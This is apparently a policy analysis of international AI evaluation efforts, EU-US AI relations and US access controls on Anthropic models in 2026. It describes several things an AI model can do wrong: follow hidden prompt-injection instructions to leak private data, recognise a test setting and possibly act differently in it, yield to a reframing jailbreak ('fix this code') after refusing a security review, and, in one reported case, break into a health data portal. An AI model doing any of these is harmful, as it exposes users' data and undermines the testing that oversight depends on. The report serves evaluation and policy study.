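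In the third test, which only the Americans ran, the model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. But the testers had written all their examples of step-by-step reasoning in English, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. Members concluded that they needed native speakers to make such tests fairer.

### Testing safeguards in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which involved native speakers. The institutes translated more than 6,000 English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Swahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, although they translated only part of the set into some languages. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, copyright and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

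Singapore ran two models in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin. People who knew each language then judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning it was relevant and did not enable harm. A third model also graded the responses, so the institutes could compare its grades with the human judgments.

On average, people found 85.1 percent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, with results within about 10 to 15 percent of the English ones. They were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreaks. On privacy, however, results were worse in English than in several other languages.

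The AI grader was less reliable than these averages might suggest. It disagreed with people on 18.9 percent of the Japanese responses, 15.0 percent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 percent of the Mandarin ones. Most often, it had accepted a response that gave harmful help after a warning. For example, one prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would need and recommended legal advice. The grader accepted this as factual and cautious, but the human judge thought the detail encouraged an invasion of the man's privacy.

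A grader that is wrong this often can't measure small differences between languages. In Japanese, its disagreement with people was larger than the gap between English and the other languages, so it could hide a real weakness or show one that doesn't exist.

Translation caused problems that better software would not fix, because even a faithfully translated prompt can test something different in another country. The Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses as Hong Kong immigrants in Canada would, under Canadian law. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose Canadian copyright expired in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested what it was supposed to.

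The main results come from a single run in each language, with few human judges. The published scores don't show which model received which score. Vij and colleagues describe both models as having 20 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), but the downloadable version of Mistral Large has more than 100 billion. Anyone repeating the work would have to ask which Mistral model the institutes used.

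### Agents that fail safely, or just fail

The third exercise was the Network's largest. Its first part, described in Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, tested whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. The agents could use simulated tools, such as a fake email account, so they could not harm anyone. In some tasks, the user asked for something malicious, such as a fake passport. In others, the user's request was harmless, but a file or website contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger.

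Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. The institutes translated the tasks and parts of the tools' code into eight languages. This was difficult because a tool could stop working if a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool.

The better of the two agents passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average across languages, and the other about 23 percent. These rates were far lower than in the language tests, but the two exercises used different models and tasks. An agent could also fail without doing anything harmful, by refusing a harmless request or, in some tasks, by not managing to use its tools. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless tasks went wrong during execution.

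The Canadian team found the opposite problem in Farsi. One agent did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English on tests for leaks of sensitive information, which looked like stronger safeguards. But the agents' actions included many more failed attempts to use tools in Farsi, and they seemed to resist hidden instructions partly because they weren't able to follow them. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language, so a government that relied on the pass rate alone could be falsely reassured.

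The two AI graders were less reliable at grading agents than the single grader had been at grading chat responses. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. When they disagreed, the AI graders were usually too lenient. Some agents recognised that they were in a simulation, and one generated false personal data while warning that such simulations should be used responsibly. Agents that recognised the simulation might have behaved differently with a real person's data.

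### What changed the hacking scores

For the second part of the exercise, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two downloadable models, labelled E and F, on hacking challenges. They used 40 challenges from Cybench, in a version CAISI built, and 79 from the InterCode collection. They ran ten attempts at each challenge, then changed one setting at a time to see how much each one affected the results.

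| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| InterCode instead of Cybench | Much higher scores: 67.5 percent against 10.5 for Model E, and 56.5 against 8.2 for Model F |
| More randomness in the model's output ("temperature") | Model E's scores fell; Model F's hardly changed |
| Twice as much text per attempt | Almost no extra successes |
| Different instructions on how to reason | No significant effect |
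| One of the main tools removed | No significant effect, but far more text used |
| Ten attempts per challenge instead of five | Little reduction in uncertainty |

In the pilot, by contrast, small differences in method had mattered a great deal. The two findings are compatible. The pilot's maths scores differed because the set-up lost correct answers, whereas most of the changes in the hacking tests left the models another way to succeed. For example, when the testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the models ran Python through the command line instead. The institutes also tested only two models and a few variations, so other changes could still matter.

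Faults in the challenges themselves caused more trouble. The instructions for one challenge were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 13 percent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 percent of Model F's. The models could have worked around many of these faults, so the faults don't explain all the failures, but the scores probably understate the models' abilities.

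Scores also depend on how repeated attempts are counted. Model F solved 57 percent of the InterCode challenges in some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same with 49 percent. These challenges all count as solved if one success in ten attempts is enough, as in the main hacking scores of the US-UK tests, but the failed attempts lower the average success rate.

The report on these tests contains an error that could mislead other testers. Its detailed results show that Model E did worse at higher temperatures, but its closing recommendations name Model F instead. The detailed results are probably right because they include measurements showing that Model E's average InterCode score fell by 39 percent between the lowest and highest temperatures. They also attribute the difference between the models to other settings that limited the randomness of Model F's output.

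### From joint tests to written guidance

Adan and colleagues found no published joint exercise after July 2025. The Network has since focused on guidance for how others should test. In February 2026 it published eight points of agreement and five open questions, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. NIST called the consensus "preliminary" and described it more narrowly, as covering automated evaluations.

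The points are general enough that few testers would object to them. For example, evaluators should decide what to measure before they start and make their main findings understandable to non-specialists. Harder questions remained open, such as which findings evaluators should keep secret and what they should do first when money is short.

Members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first detailed guidance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Network published it as *Best Practice* (2026) under its new name, abbreviated NAAIMES. The table compares this guidance with the February text.

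| Subject | February 2026 consensus | July 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a realistic performance from the model | Adjust prompts and settings to suit the purpose | As a starting point, adjust them on 70–80 percent of the questions and report results only on the 20–30 percent held back |
| Letting others repeat the test | Explain methods and choices | Keep full records of inputs and outputs, the model version, its provider, the code version and all settings |
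| Checking quality | Use checks such as reading transcripts | Start with small trial runs; read failed attempts; compare AI graders with people on a sample |
| Uncertainty | Include estimates | Run each question several times; report standard errors or similar measures |

The guidance also says that evaluators who compare models should always score the answers in the same way, but may give models different prompts if they want to know the best each can do. By this standard, the institutes were right to correct the maths scores in the pilot, and the different instructions in the reading test were acceptable as long as each institute explained what it was trying to measure.

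Neither document is binding, even on the Network's members. The guidance is written for third-party evaluators, such as companies that test models for businesses and governments. The EU's code of practice is also voluntary, but companies that sign it must make their evaluations reproducible and valid, as the guidance notes. The AI Office could use the Network's guidance to judge whether a signatory had tested its model properly.

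Britain coordinated the group, and the United States did not join the last exercise. But this guidance builds mainly on an American document, NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated testing that NIST opened for public comment until the end of March 2026.

Several members wrote companion articles on the open questions. Canada's article argues for being as open as possible while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or get past a model's safeguards. France's article advises evaluators with little money to ask first which decision their results could change.

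### How far the methods travel

The exercises show that testing software can move between countries fairly easily. The American and Singaporean institutes got maths scores within 0.2 points of each other once they had shared code and records. British, European and Australian testers could all use an American version of Cybench. Testers still had to examine the results closely, because two institutes can run the same code and both miss the same misnamed file.

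A partner can copy a scoring rule quickly, but it needs people who know the language, the law and local habits to judge whether a response is harmful. The AI graders were least reliable with agents working in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institution belonged to the Network, so Singapore's team handled the Hindi analysis.

The exercises provide less evidence about whether every member could repeat the tests alone. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three, although both did substantial work on the results. Kenya's fraud tasks ran on Singapore's system, with Singapore's scoring. The records don't show whether the two countries chose these roles or lacked the means to take on others. Adan and colleagues recommend that participants get direct access to the models and lead at least part of an exercise, which would show more clearly whether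 the skills had spread.

None of the exercises could have shown whether a new frontier model was safe to release. Unlike the US-UK tests of 2024, they used only models already public. The institutes also knew that two of the pilot's three tests were probably too easy to distinguish good models from better ones. A government that wanted to judge a release would need much harder tests and more time to draw out the model's full capabilities.

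The July guidance doesn't fill this gap. It leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, as well as studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, though the Network plans to address agents next. It also excludes how to interpret results. The members have agreed on how to report an evaluation's uncertainty, but not on what score would be good enough.

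## What the Trade and Technology Council delivered, and EU-US dealings since 2024

The Trade and Technology Council's finished work on AI was mainly a shared list of terms and a study of AI's effect on jobs. Unlike the Network, the Council never tested an AI model. One of its co-chairs also proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which the G7 later took up. The Council has held no ministerial meeting since April 2024. The EU and the United States still discuss AI, but now mostly in terms of supply chains, exports and access to American models.

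### What became of the Roadmap

The table compares the two sides' plans, most of them from the Joint Roadmap of December 2022, with what they are publicly known to have done.

| Plan | How far it got | Known effect on a law, standard or test |
|---|---|---|
| Shared list of AI terms | Finished in May 2023; second edition in April 2024 | None |
| Study of AI and jobs | Finished in December 2022 | None |
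| Survey of AI standards | Begun; experts mapped each side's part in standards work | None |
| Shared hub of metrics and tools | Apparently dropped; no public website | None |
| Tracker of AI risks | Begun; an expert group, but no public tracker | None |
| Benchmarks and evaluations of risks | Apparently dropped; nothing published | None |
| Joint research on weather, energy, health and other subjects | Begun under an arrangement of January 2023 | None |
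| Dialogue between the EU AI Office and US AISI | Begun; one technical session in July 2024 | None |

The list of terms made the most progress. Its first edition, released at the Luleå meeting, covered 65 terms. The experts compared how each side used a term and offered a common definition. The list came out before negotiators settled the main points of the EU AI Act in December 2023, but there is no public sign that it influenced the Act. The two sides had more success agreeing on vocabulary through the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that includes the United States and most EU members. The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023, and the EU largely adopted that wording in the Act.

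The experts completed the first short-term step on standards, which was to identify the AI standards each side was helping to write. The next step was to choose some of these for closer cooperation, but the two sides do not seem to have published a selection. This work may have led European and American experts to cooperate more closely in international standards bodies, but outsiders would struggle to see this because a finished standard does not show who persuaded whom.

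The hub and the risk tracker may have lost much of their purpose in 2023, when the OECD opened a public catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI and a website that collects reports of AI incidents. Both cover more countries than the Council's versions would have. Officials also had no budget for a website, so they had little reason to duplicate the OECD's work.

The AI Office and US AISI began the dialogue they had promised in Leuven with a meeting in Washington in July 2024. They discussed publicly funded computing power, socially useful AI such as weather forecasting, and how to mark AI-generated content so that people can recognise it. These were uncontroversial subjects for a first meeting, only distantly related to testing whether a particular model can help someone attack a power grid. The two bodies do not seem to have announced another bilateral meeting.

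Both also belong to the Network, whose hacking exercise in July 2025 is probably the closest they have come to a joint test. The AI Office used challenges from CAISI in that exercise, but the Americans did not take part.

### How the code of conduct reached the G7

At the press conference in Luleå on 31 May 2023, Margrethe Vestager announced that the EU and the United States would draft a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies within weeks. The AI Act was still years away from applying in full, and she wanted something for companies to sign in the meantime. She also hoped other countries would join.

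The Council never issued such a code. The G7 leaders had started the Hiroshima Process on advanced AI less than two weeks before the Luleå meeting, and the work moved to that process. This made sense because the EU takes part in the G7, and the larger group also brought in Japan, Britain and Canada. On 30 October 2023 the G7 published a code of eleven actions that developers should take, such as testing their models before and after release, publishing reports on what the models can and can't do, and protecting them from theft.

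The Council's influence on the G7 code is hard to judge. Vestager's announcement put a code on the agenda, and the same governments then negotiated it through the G7's Hiroshima Process. But that process already existed, and the White House obtained its own voluntary promises from seven American companies in July 2023, so the G7 might well have written a code without the Council.

In February 2025 the OECD launched a questionnaire in which companies describe how they apply the code, and about twenty organisations answered in the first round. Nobody tests the companies' models to check their answers.

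### Modest results or too few

*Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*, a March 2025 analysis by the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), calls the Council's successes "limited" but credits it with significantly improving the exchange of information. Its examples include a roadmap for 6G mobile networks, common standards for environmentally friendly public purchasing, a shared method for analysing foreign disinformation, and an early-warning mechanism for semiconductor shortages. On AI, it mentions only the agreement on terminology.

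Several of these results are more practical than anything the Council did on AI. An official who learns that a chip factory has shut down can warn the other side the same day, and both sides want such warnings. The AI work required the EU and US to agree on concepts while they disagreed about whether to regulate the technology.

Critics in the United States thought the results too small to justify the effort. The Heritage Foundation, a think tank close to Trump, questioned the Council's purpose, according to PISM. Some Democrats also considered it inefficient, and observers expected a review even if Kamala Harris won the presidency, so Trump's return does not fully explain why the Council lapsed. Its name also worked against it, because the Council rarely dealt with the trade disputes that mattered most to American politicians.

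The Council was more popular in Europe than in the United States, possibly because the two sides judged it by different standards. Regular access to three members of the American cabinet was valuable in itself to the Commission while it was negotiating major technology laws. An American official who wanted lower tariffs or fewer rules for American companies gained much less from the six meetings.

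The Council's defenders replied that its value lay partly in regular contact between officials, and cited the response to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Export control officials had by then been meeting in one of the Council's working groups for months. The United States announced sweeping controls on technology exports to Russia on the day of the invasion, and the EU adopted similar ones the next day. Officials who already knew each other's control lists and legal procedures could plausibly work faster.

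This argument has some merit, but its supporters overstate it. Britain, Canada, Japan and Australia also adopted controls similar to the American ones without belonging to the Council. The invasion gave all these governments the same urgent goal, and contact among officials helped them pursue it. The EU and the United States had no such common goal on AI. The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* says Europe should try to repeat the cooperation over Russia with AI and China, but it doesn't credit the Trade and Technology Council for that cooperation.

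### Idle, but not abolished

The Council stopped meeting, though neither side seems to have formally ended or suspended it. PISM had considered this the most likely outcome, because abolishing the Council would have required one side to take formal steps, and PISM doubted that the Trump administration would spend time on such a little-known body. By March 2025, at least one scheduled meeting had failed to take place.

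Elections on both sides had also removed most of the people who ran the TTC. Of the five co-chairs at Leuven, only Valdis Dombrovskis was still in office by February 2025, and he had moved from trade to economic policy. The TTC had no treaty or permanent secretariat, so their successors were not obliged to continue it.

PISM thought the Council might survive in a reduced form if it concentrated on uncontroversial subjects such as securing supply chains. The EU and the United States did continue to work on supply chains, but outside the Council. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips and to work with Washington on keeping technology away from "destinations of concern". The United States had also wanted European help with export controls in the Council, but now it negotiated over them while threatening tariffs.

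The Atlantic Council warns that EU-US relations on AI could drift into "managed interdependence", in which the two sides depend on each other but bargain case by case, and the US holds most of the leverage. It criticises the second Trump administration for treating allies mainly as "export destinations", but says the Biden administration also gave their interests too little weight. European governments add to the problem by having no common position on China.

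### The EU's response to the June 2026 restriction

In June 2026 the United States barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so the company switched them off for everyone. The EU had been negotiating with Anthropic over access to Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*. ENISA wanted Mythos because it can find previously unknown software weaknesses, which European banks and hospitals need to fix before someone exploits them.

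Newman (2026), in *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*, reported on 15 June that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, had called for cooperation on frontier AI and described Europe as an economic opportunity, not a security risk. Two days later, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen raised the matter at a G7 lunch in Evian, France, where Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a guest. She argued that European and American financial systems are so closely connected that both sides benefit if Europeans can safely use the best models.

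Von der Leyen praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly and offered to work with the United States on testing, according to Mediafax's *Ursula von der Leyen*, a Romanian account based on Reuters. She did not attack the restriction. She argued, roughly, that we test planes before we fly them, and noted that the EU and the United States already lead the world in aviation safety.

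Unlike aircraft, AI systems go through no US approval process whose results the EU could accept. Under a binding agreement in force since 2011, European and American aviation regulators rely on much of each other's certification work. Each can legally ground aircraft, and each knows what the other checks. Even so, European regulators insisted on their own review of the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes.

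The EU also had no legal means of getting the models back. The AI Office's powers over developers did not take effect until August and would have been of little use against a US order that kept the model out of Europe. The Commission could only try persuasion, so it arranged a meeting with Anthropic in San Francisco, which ENISA officials were to attend, and held talks in Washington. The reports on these contacts do not mention the Trade and Technology Council, although the two sides had created it to deal with problems such as access to technology.

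### A one-page offer

While the EU was discussing the restriction, the United States offered it a partnership on AI. Ambassadors of the EU's member states heard about the proposal in the week of 22 June, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Bulgarian site Investor.bg. The one-page draft covered regulation that favours innovation, joint research and exports, and investment.

Some governments feared that Washington would use the partnership to promote its own AI industry. They had reason to, since the draft provided for joint exports of the "AI stack" (the chips, data centres, models and software that a country needs to run AI), and American companies dominate most of that stack. The draft apparently offered no assurance that Europeans would keep access to the models in it.

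The passages Bloomberg quoted match the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published in full, so the Americans seem to have offered the EU a standard text. India had already signed a version with the United States. In a post quoted by Lokmat Times, the US official Jacob Helberg said the two countries had pledged "to adopt and mainstream regulatory regimes" that promote innovation. In the later statement, governments only "support the adoption of policies and frameworks" for this purpose, wording that is easier for a government with an AI law to sign.

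Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, presented the statement at a summit in Washington on 25 June. "Governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction," he said, according to The Tribune's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods*. The US government had cut off foreign users of two American models that same month.

By October, 54 states had joined the statement, according to Bulgaria's Standart, which reported the figure when the Bulgarian government approved joining. It is unclear whether the EU has signed as a body, but Bulgaria's separate decision suggests that each member state has to decide for itself.

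### The EU joins Pax Silica

The June summit was a meeting of Pax Silica, a US-led group that tries to make the supply chains behind AI less dependent on China. The US State Department launched the group in December 2025. On 23 June 2026 Roberto Viola, the Commission's director-general for communications and technology, signed its declaration in Washington for the EU, according to XYZ.pl's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*, which is based on a report by the Polish news agency PAP. Germany, the Netherlands and Greece signed on the same day. Two days later, a Commission spokesperson confirmed the EU's entry, CNA reported.

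Sweden and Finland had already joined Pax Silica, and the Commission saw a common European membership as a way to avoid a split, according to *美国据称寻求与欧盟建立AI伙伴关系* (李). France was the main holdout among the large member states. French critics called the plan an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026). Tao writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in playing up European doubts, but the Commission's efforts to win over France suggest that the French objections were real.

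The EU took on no legal duties by joining, and the Commission called the declaration a political statement. Helberg, the group's founder, expected it to grow to 24 members that week and considered it better suited to AI than the G7 or G20. He told the Financial Times that no other group was "purpose-built to manage the AI economy", according to Brussels Report. He also presented Pax Silica as an alternative to the "digital sovereignty" promoted in a United Nations agreement, which he thinks encourages countries to duplicate each other's investments. When the EU joined, the Commission was itself calling for more digital sovereignty, one of its main aims.

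Helberg promised "not another international bureaucracy", and the group started with projects. The United States committed $50 million to a system for speeding trusted cargo through Panama, and Stanford University was to help run a training programme for manufacturers.

Within five months, Pax Silica was also planning working groups. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain, signed the San Francisco Declaration, a political commitment to protect the technologies and infrastructure that AI depends on. According to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*, the five proposed groups would deal with regulation, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure trade hubs, and "SI security and resilience". SI, or "super intelligence", is Trump's name for AI.

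The EU was not among the first signatories. European governments had objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and possible limits on their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The term matters because in European debates it usually means a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, so a government that signed a text about protecting "SI supply chains" might seem to endorse the pursuit of such a system. This disagreement over terminology came two and a half years after the EU and the United States updated their shared list of AI terms.

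Helberg expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign the following week, according to a Financial Times report cited in UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration*. There seems to be no public confirmation that they did. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco* points out that the declaration is non-binding and provides no money, so the delay may matter little. But governments that sign late may find that others have already decided which technologies count as sensitive.

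### From trustworthy AI to trusted suppliers

The 2022 Roadmap used "trustworthy" to describe an AI system itself, whoever had made it, while the 2026 documents mostly use "trusted" to describe a partner, a supplier or a network. A chatbot from an allied country could be trusted in this later sense even if it gave dangerous advice.

| | Joint Roadmap, 2022 | Pax Silica Declaration | AI Opportunity Partnership, 2026 |
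|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Compatible ways to measure AI and manage its risks | Secure supply chains and investment | Growth, investment and joint exports |
| Regulation | Each side keeps its own approach | Cooperation in enforcing policies that protect technology | Support for rules that favour innovation |
| Testing of models | Planned benchmarks and evaluations | None | None |
| Safety content | Definitions, metrics, tracking of risks | "Trustworthy systems" are essential | "Secure and trusted" AI |

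One sentence in the Pax Silica Declaration, as published by the Government of Lithuania, recalls the older approach. It states that "trustworthy systems are essential" to the members' security and prosperity, but the declaration doesn't define such systems or propose any way to test them. The declaration lists "frontier foundation models", along with minerals and shipping, among the parts of the supply chain on which members should cooperate. Neither the declaration nor the AI Opportunity statement uses the words "safety" or "risk".

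The planned group on security and resilience could change this. The State Department's summary, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), doesn't specify whether the group would examine how models behave or only protect chips, data centres and cables from attack. The rest of the programme makes the narrower role more likely. That would still help safety a little, because a stolen model can end up with people who remove its safeguards.

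### Safety talks outside the partnership

The EU kept raising AI safety in other forums. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory tests of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security but acknowledged that Washington opposed one because it feared the effect on innovation.

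Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, said that month that he would argue for EU-US cooperation on AI. But he added that the United States would not let others regulate its companies so heavily that they could not outpace China, according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*. This position leaves room for shared research or warnings about attacks, but very little for mandatory tests that could delay an American model.

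After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Brussels hoped for a better reception. Von der Leyen said that the EU could now discuss global rules with Congress, though it would take time, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. That hope may be premature, because the president still conducts foreign policy and can veto bills.

Meanwhile, the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic directly how many safety incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Such questions can produce more information about a particular model than the Trade and Technology Council did. But they don't give the EU the findings of American government testers, and a company can answer only for its own systems.

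In December 2026 von der Leyen told a technology summit in Paris that the United States and China had both restricted access to the most advanced technology over the past year. She called for investment where the risks of dependence were greatest, according to CursDeGuvernare's *8 companii europene din Franța, Germania și Țările de Jos*. Six months earlier, in Evian, she had described the United States as a partner whose technology Europeans trusted.

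## How US controls on model access affected British testing in 2026

American restrictions on new AI models affected Britain differently from the EU. The EU was still negotiating for access to Anthropic's Mythos when the United States cut off foreign access in June 2026, whereas UK AISI was already testing Anthropic's models before release. In September, however, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it. The press then reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to let US authorities test new models first. By mid-October the US government had apparently dropped the request.

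The evidence for these events varies in quality.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Best public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The US bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's published statement; a US official confirmed which department sent the order |
| 26 June | The US lets a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 | The commerce secretary's letter, quoted in the press |
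| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 comes out without a British test | Anthropic's announcement of US-only access; a letter from UK AISI's director |
| Reported 24 September | A White House office asks OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US test new models before Britain | Two unnamed sources; a British official confirmed the report |
| Reported 11 October | The US drops the request | A newspaper report; a British minister's remarks the next day |
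| 12 October | UK AISI is testing the latest models | The minister's public statement |

The officials who confirmed the June order and the September request did so anonymously, so their confirmation carries less weight than a public statement would.

### The June order

Export controls require a government licence before certain goods, software or technical information can go to foreigners. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order under these controls to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national", including its own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company switched both models off for all customers, presumably because it couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at short notice. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according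 to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

The order came after Amazon's chief executive warned the administration that one of the company's researchers had found a jailbreak in Fable 5, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. Officials feared that attackers could use the jailbreak to break into computer systems.

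Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had asked to assess the research, described the method in comments quoted in iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The researchers gave several models code with known or planted flaws and asked for a security review, which Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and turned the output, partly by hand, into scripts that test the repairs. Moussouris argued that a developer couldn't block such requests without making the model worse at fixing software.

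Anthropic also thought the finding too minor to justify the order. It said other public models could find the same flaws, and that applying the order's standard to everyone would stop all new releases. But it accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. The company had a commercial interest in this position, though 42 security specialists and executives took a similar view in an open letter. They addressed it to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose White House office reportedly made the request in September.

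The administration's case is harder to judge because its letter gave no details of the security concern. In a House of Lords debate on 16 June, one member defended the order as an urgent response to a security flaw, made under the laws available and with no hidden agenda.

In the debate, which the website Westminster Brief reproduces, the minister said that UK AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have access to both models before their release. The government had also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on how to protect themselves against models like these. If British testers see a model only after its release, such advice may come too late to help against the first attacks.

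According to Anthropic, the June order had no exception for allied governments, so UK AISI's British staff would have lost any access they still had. The minister did not address this and, when asked whether Britain had sought assurances about when the controls would end, said only that the government was in touch with Washington and that it wasn't for British ministers to discuss American export decisions.

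### A list of trusted organisations

Two weeks later, Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners". *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) broke the news on 26 June. The list of partners had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The exemption also covered their foreign employees. British engineers at listed American companies could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but British government testers apparently could not.

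It is less clear when the remaining restrictions ended. Anthropic kept its most advanced models off the world market for several weeks, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of a Financial Times report. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was also dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

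Reddie points out that export controls were written for things that cross a border, but a frontier model can stay on a computer in the United States while people abroad use it over the internet. It is still legally unclear whether answering a question from London counts as an export. A court might decide that it doesn't, but Anthropic complied at once, so the order had its effect without a ruling.

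In August, the Financial Times reported that the British Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to US models.

### Mythos 5.1 and the director's letter

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. It presented the model as its most advanced for biology and cybersecurity, and relaxed some safeguards so partners could use it for security work. With this release, UK AISI missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

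Nobody has publicly established who made the decision. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, writes that Anthropic declined to submit the model. The Financial Times reported that some British officials suspected Washington had asked the company to hold it back, but had no confirmation. Anthropic's announcement is consistent with either account. The company said that the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to include more partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

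A British government source told the Financial Times that national security officials were worried and feared the start of a trend. Publicly, however, a Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that UK AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the week before, ahead of its public release.

Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. The committee was most likely the Commons Business and Trade Committee, whose chair had complained to him on 7 September that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request. That complaint (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*) concerned an inquiry into AI and the workforce and did not mention Mythos 5.1.

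According to The Indian Express, UK AISI wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. Britain had therefore not been singled out, but it got no exception despite its years of work with Anthropic. Britain's newer partners in Canada, Australia and Norway couldn't have helped because they didn't have the model either.

De Zoete cited the test of GPT-6 Astra as evidence that the institute still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. Mint quoted him as writing that the institute could test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

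This is a reasonable defence. If the leading developers' models are similarly capable, testing one company's best model gives a fair idea of what the others can do, and a small institute can't test everything. But the defence works better for capabilities than for safeguards, which each company designs for itself. The British government could have learned from a test of Astra roughly how well new models break into networks, but not how easily someone could misuse Mythos 5.1.

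### The request to let US authorities test first

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until US authorities had reviewed them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Stan (2026) wrote in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, an account of the Politico report, that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

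The senior official gave two reasons for the request:

- The developers are American, and the US government has followed this policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".
- The government wants to make sure American systems are secure before it lets partners have the models.

The second reason is somewhat persuasive. If a new model can find flaws in software that American hospitals and power companies use, each additional organisation with access slightly raises the chance that someone will steal the model or leak what it found. Getting the model first gives the Americans time to fix those flaws. The risk was also real, since Australian officials had just disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June.

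But the delay this argument supports can, in practice, amount to exclusion. In 2024 the British and American institutes each had only "a limited period" with a model before its release. If American reviewers take most of that period, British testers may get the model a few days before launch, or after it. The US government could avoid this by having both institutes test at the same time, as they did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

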